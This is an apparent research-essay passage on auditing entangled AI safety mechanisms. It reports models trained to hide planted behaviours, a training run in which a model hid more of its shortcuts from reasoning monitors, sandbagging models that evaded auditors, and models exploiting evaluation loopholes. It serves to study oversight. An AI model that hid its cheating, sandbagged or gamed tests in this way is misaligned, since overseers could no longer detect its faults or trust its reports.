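An auditor who finds a fault usually wants the developer to fix it without changing anything else. When the faulty part is separate from the rest of the model, the fix barely affects most other tasks, and the developer can focus on retesting a few related ones. With strong entanglement, gradient interference can spread the effects of the fix, so the developer has to retest much more of the model and may have to fix side effects too.

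Repairs can have side effects even in models without deliberate entanglement. When Maskey and colleagues corrected Llama's mistaken refusals, they also removed many of its correct ones. The effect of deliberate entanglement would depend on which kinds of training it linked. SEAM models could still learn most harmless tasks about as well as the original models. Teaching a SEAM model to answer legitimate questions about poisons might be riskier, because the training examples would resemble harmful data, and SEAM makes training on harmful data degrade general ability.

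Sheshadri and colleagues trained the hidden behaviour as one set of added weights, froze it, then trained the secrecy as a second set and added the two together. Keeping the sets separate is convenient because anyone with both could subtract the secrecy and test the behaviour underneath, or replace one set without retraining the other. An entangled model would have no separate set of weights to subtract.

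Rechecking behaviour is easier, because an auditor can run the same tests after every update. Anthropic also developed an agent that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A developer could use tests like these on an entangled model without knowing how the model works. The tests would show whether a known behaviour had changed, but could miss side effects that nobody had thought to test.

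### Training that hides the evidence

A recent accident at Google shows how training can reduce the visible signs of a problem without reducing the problem. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors read this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

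Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the model used language associated with shortcuts 61% less often over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These figures imply that openly acknowledged shortcuts fell by much less than the 61% suggests. Suppose the solution features accurately track the number of shortcuts, so that it rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or by 10%. An auditor who counted suspicious words would still have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

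The run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run without the accidental penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The accident is only an analogue for entanglement, because it concerns written text rather than shared directions or weights. It is most relevant to developers who penalise a model whenever a probe detects its safety mechanism, because that penalty would also act on the evidence an auditor uses. SEAM applies no such penalty, so developers can try to entangle safety with capability without this particular danger.

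AuditBench similarly found that its stronger secrecy training, which penalised models for confessing, made their hidden behaviours harder to find than training on examples of discreet answers did. The models still had the behaviours. Researchers have therefore measured how training against the signs that auditors look for affects auditability, but the effect of entanglement is still conjecture.

### What remains possible without a separate mechanism

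Auditors could still examine an entangled model with behavioural tests, which need no separable mechanism and were the most successful approach in AuditBench. Anthropic's third agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours without looking inside the model. However, a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Features may also be readable even when they are spread across a network. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It takes in activations from a whole layer, so it does not need a safety feature to have its own neurons. In AuditBench, an activation oracle helped the agent find the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts. The oracle gives an auditor a lead to follow up with questions, but it does not show what would happen if the developer removed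 the feature. The bias in this test also came from narrow fine-tuning.

Behavioural tests are weakest when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from inputs and outputs alone. Auditors most need internal evidence in cases like these, so losing the ability to isolate and alter a mechanism would matter more than the AuditBench averages suggest.

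### Tamper resistance in released models

Developers' documents offer little evidence that tamper resistance has moved from research into major releases. The Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested had ordinary safeguards, such as training on example answers and on preferences between answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests and filtered hazardous material from its training data. Wallace and colleagues say developers will probably need methods that prevent users from tuning a model for certain tasks, including TAR and self-destructing models.

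Testing without safeguards also seemed rare in 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what three leading open-weight developers had disclosed. Meta said it had assessed the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba reported a short safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, apparently with the model's refusals in place, and DeepSeek reported none for R1.

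Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, and such a plan does not establish that a company's models resist tampering. OpenAI released gpt-oss after its own staff had removed nearly all of the model's refusals with only mild adjustments to the training settings. It justified the release largely by arguing that the altered model could add little to what other models already offered.
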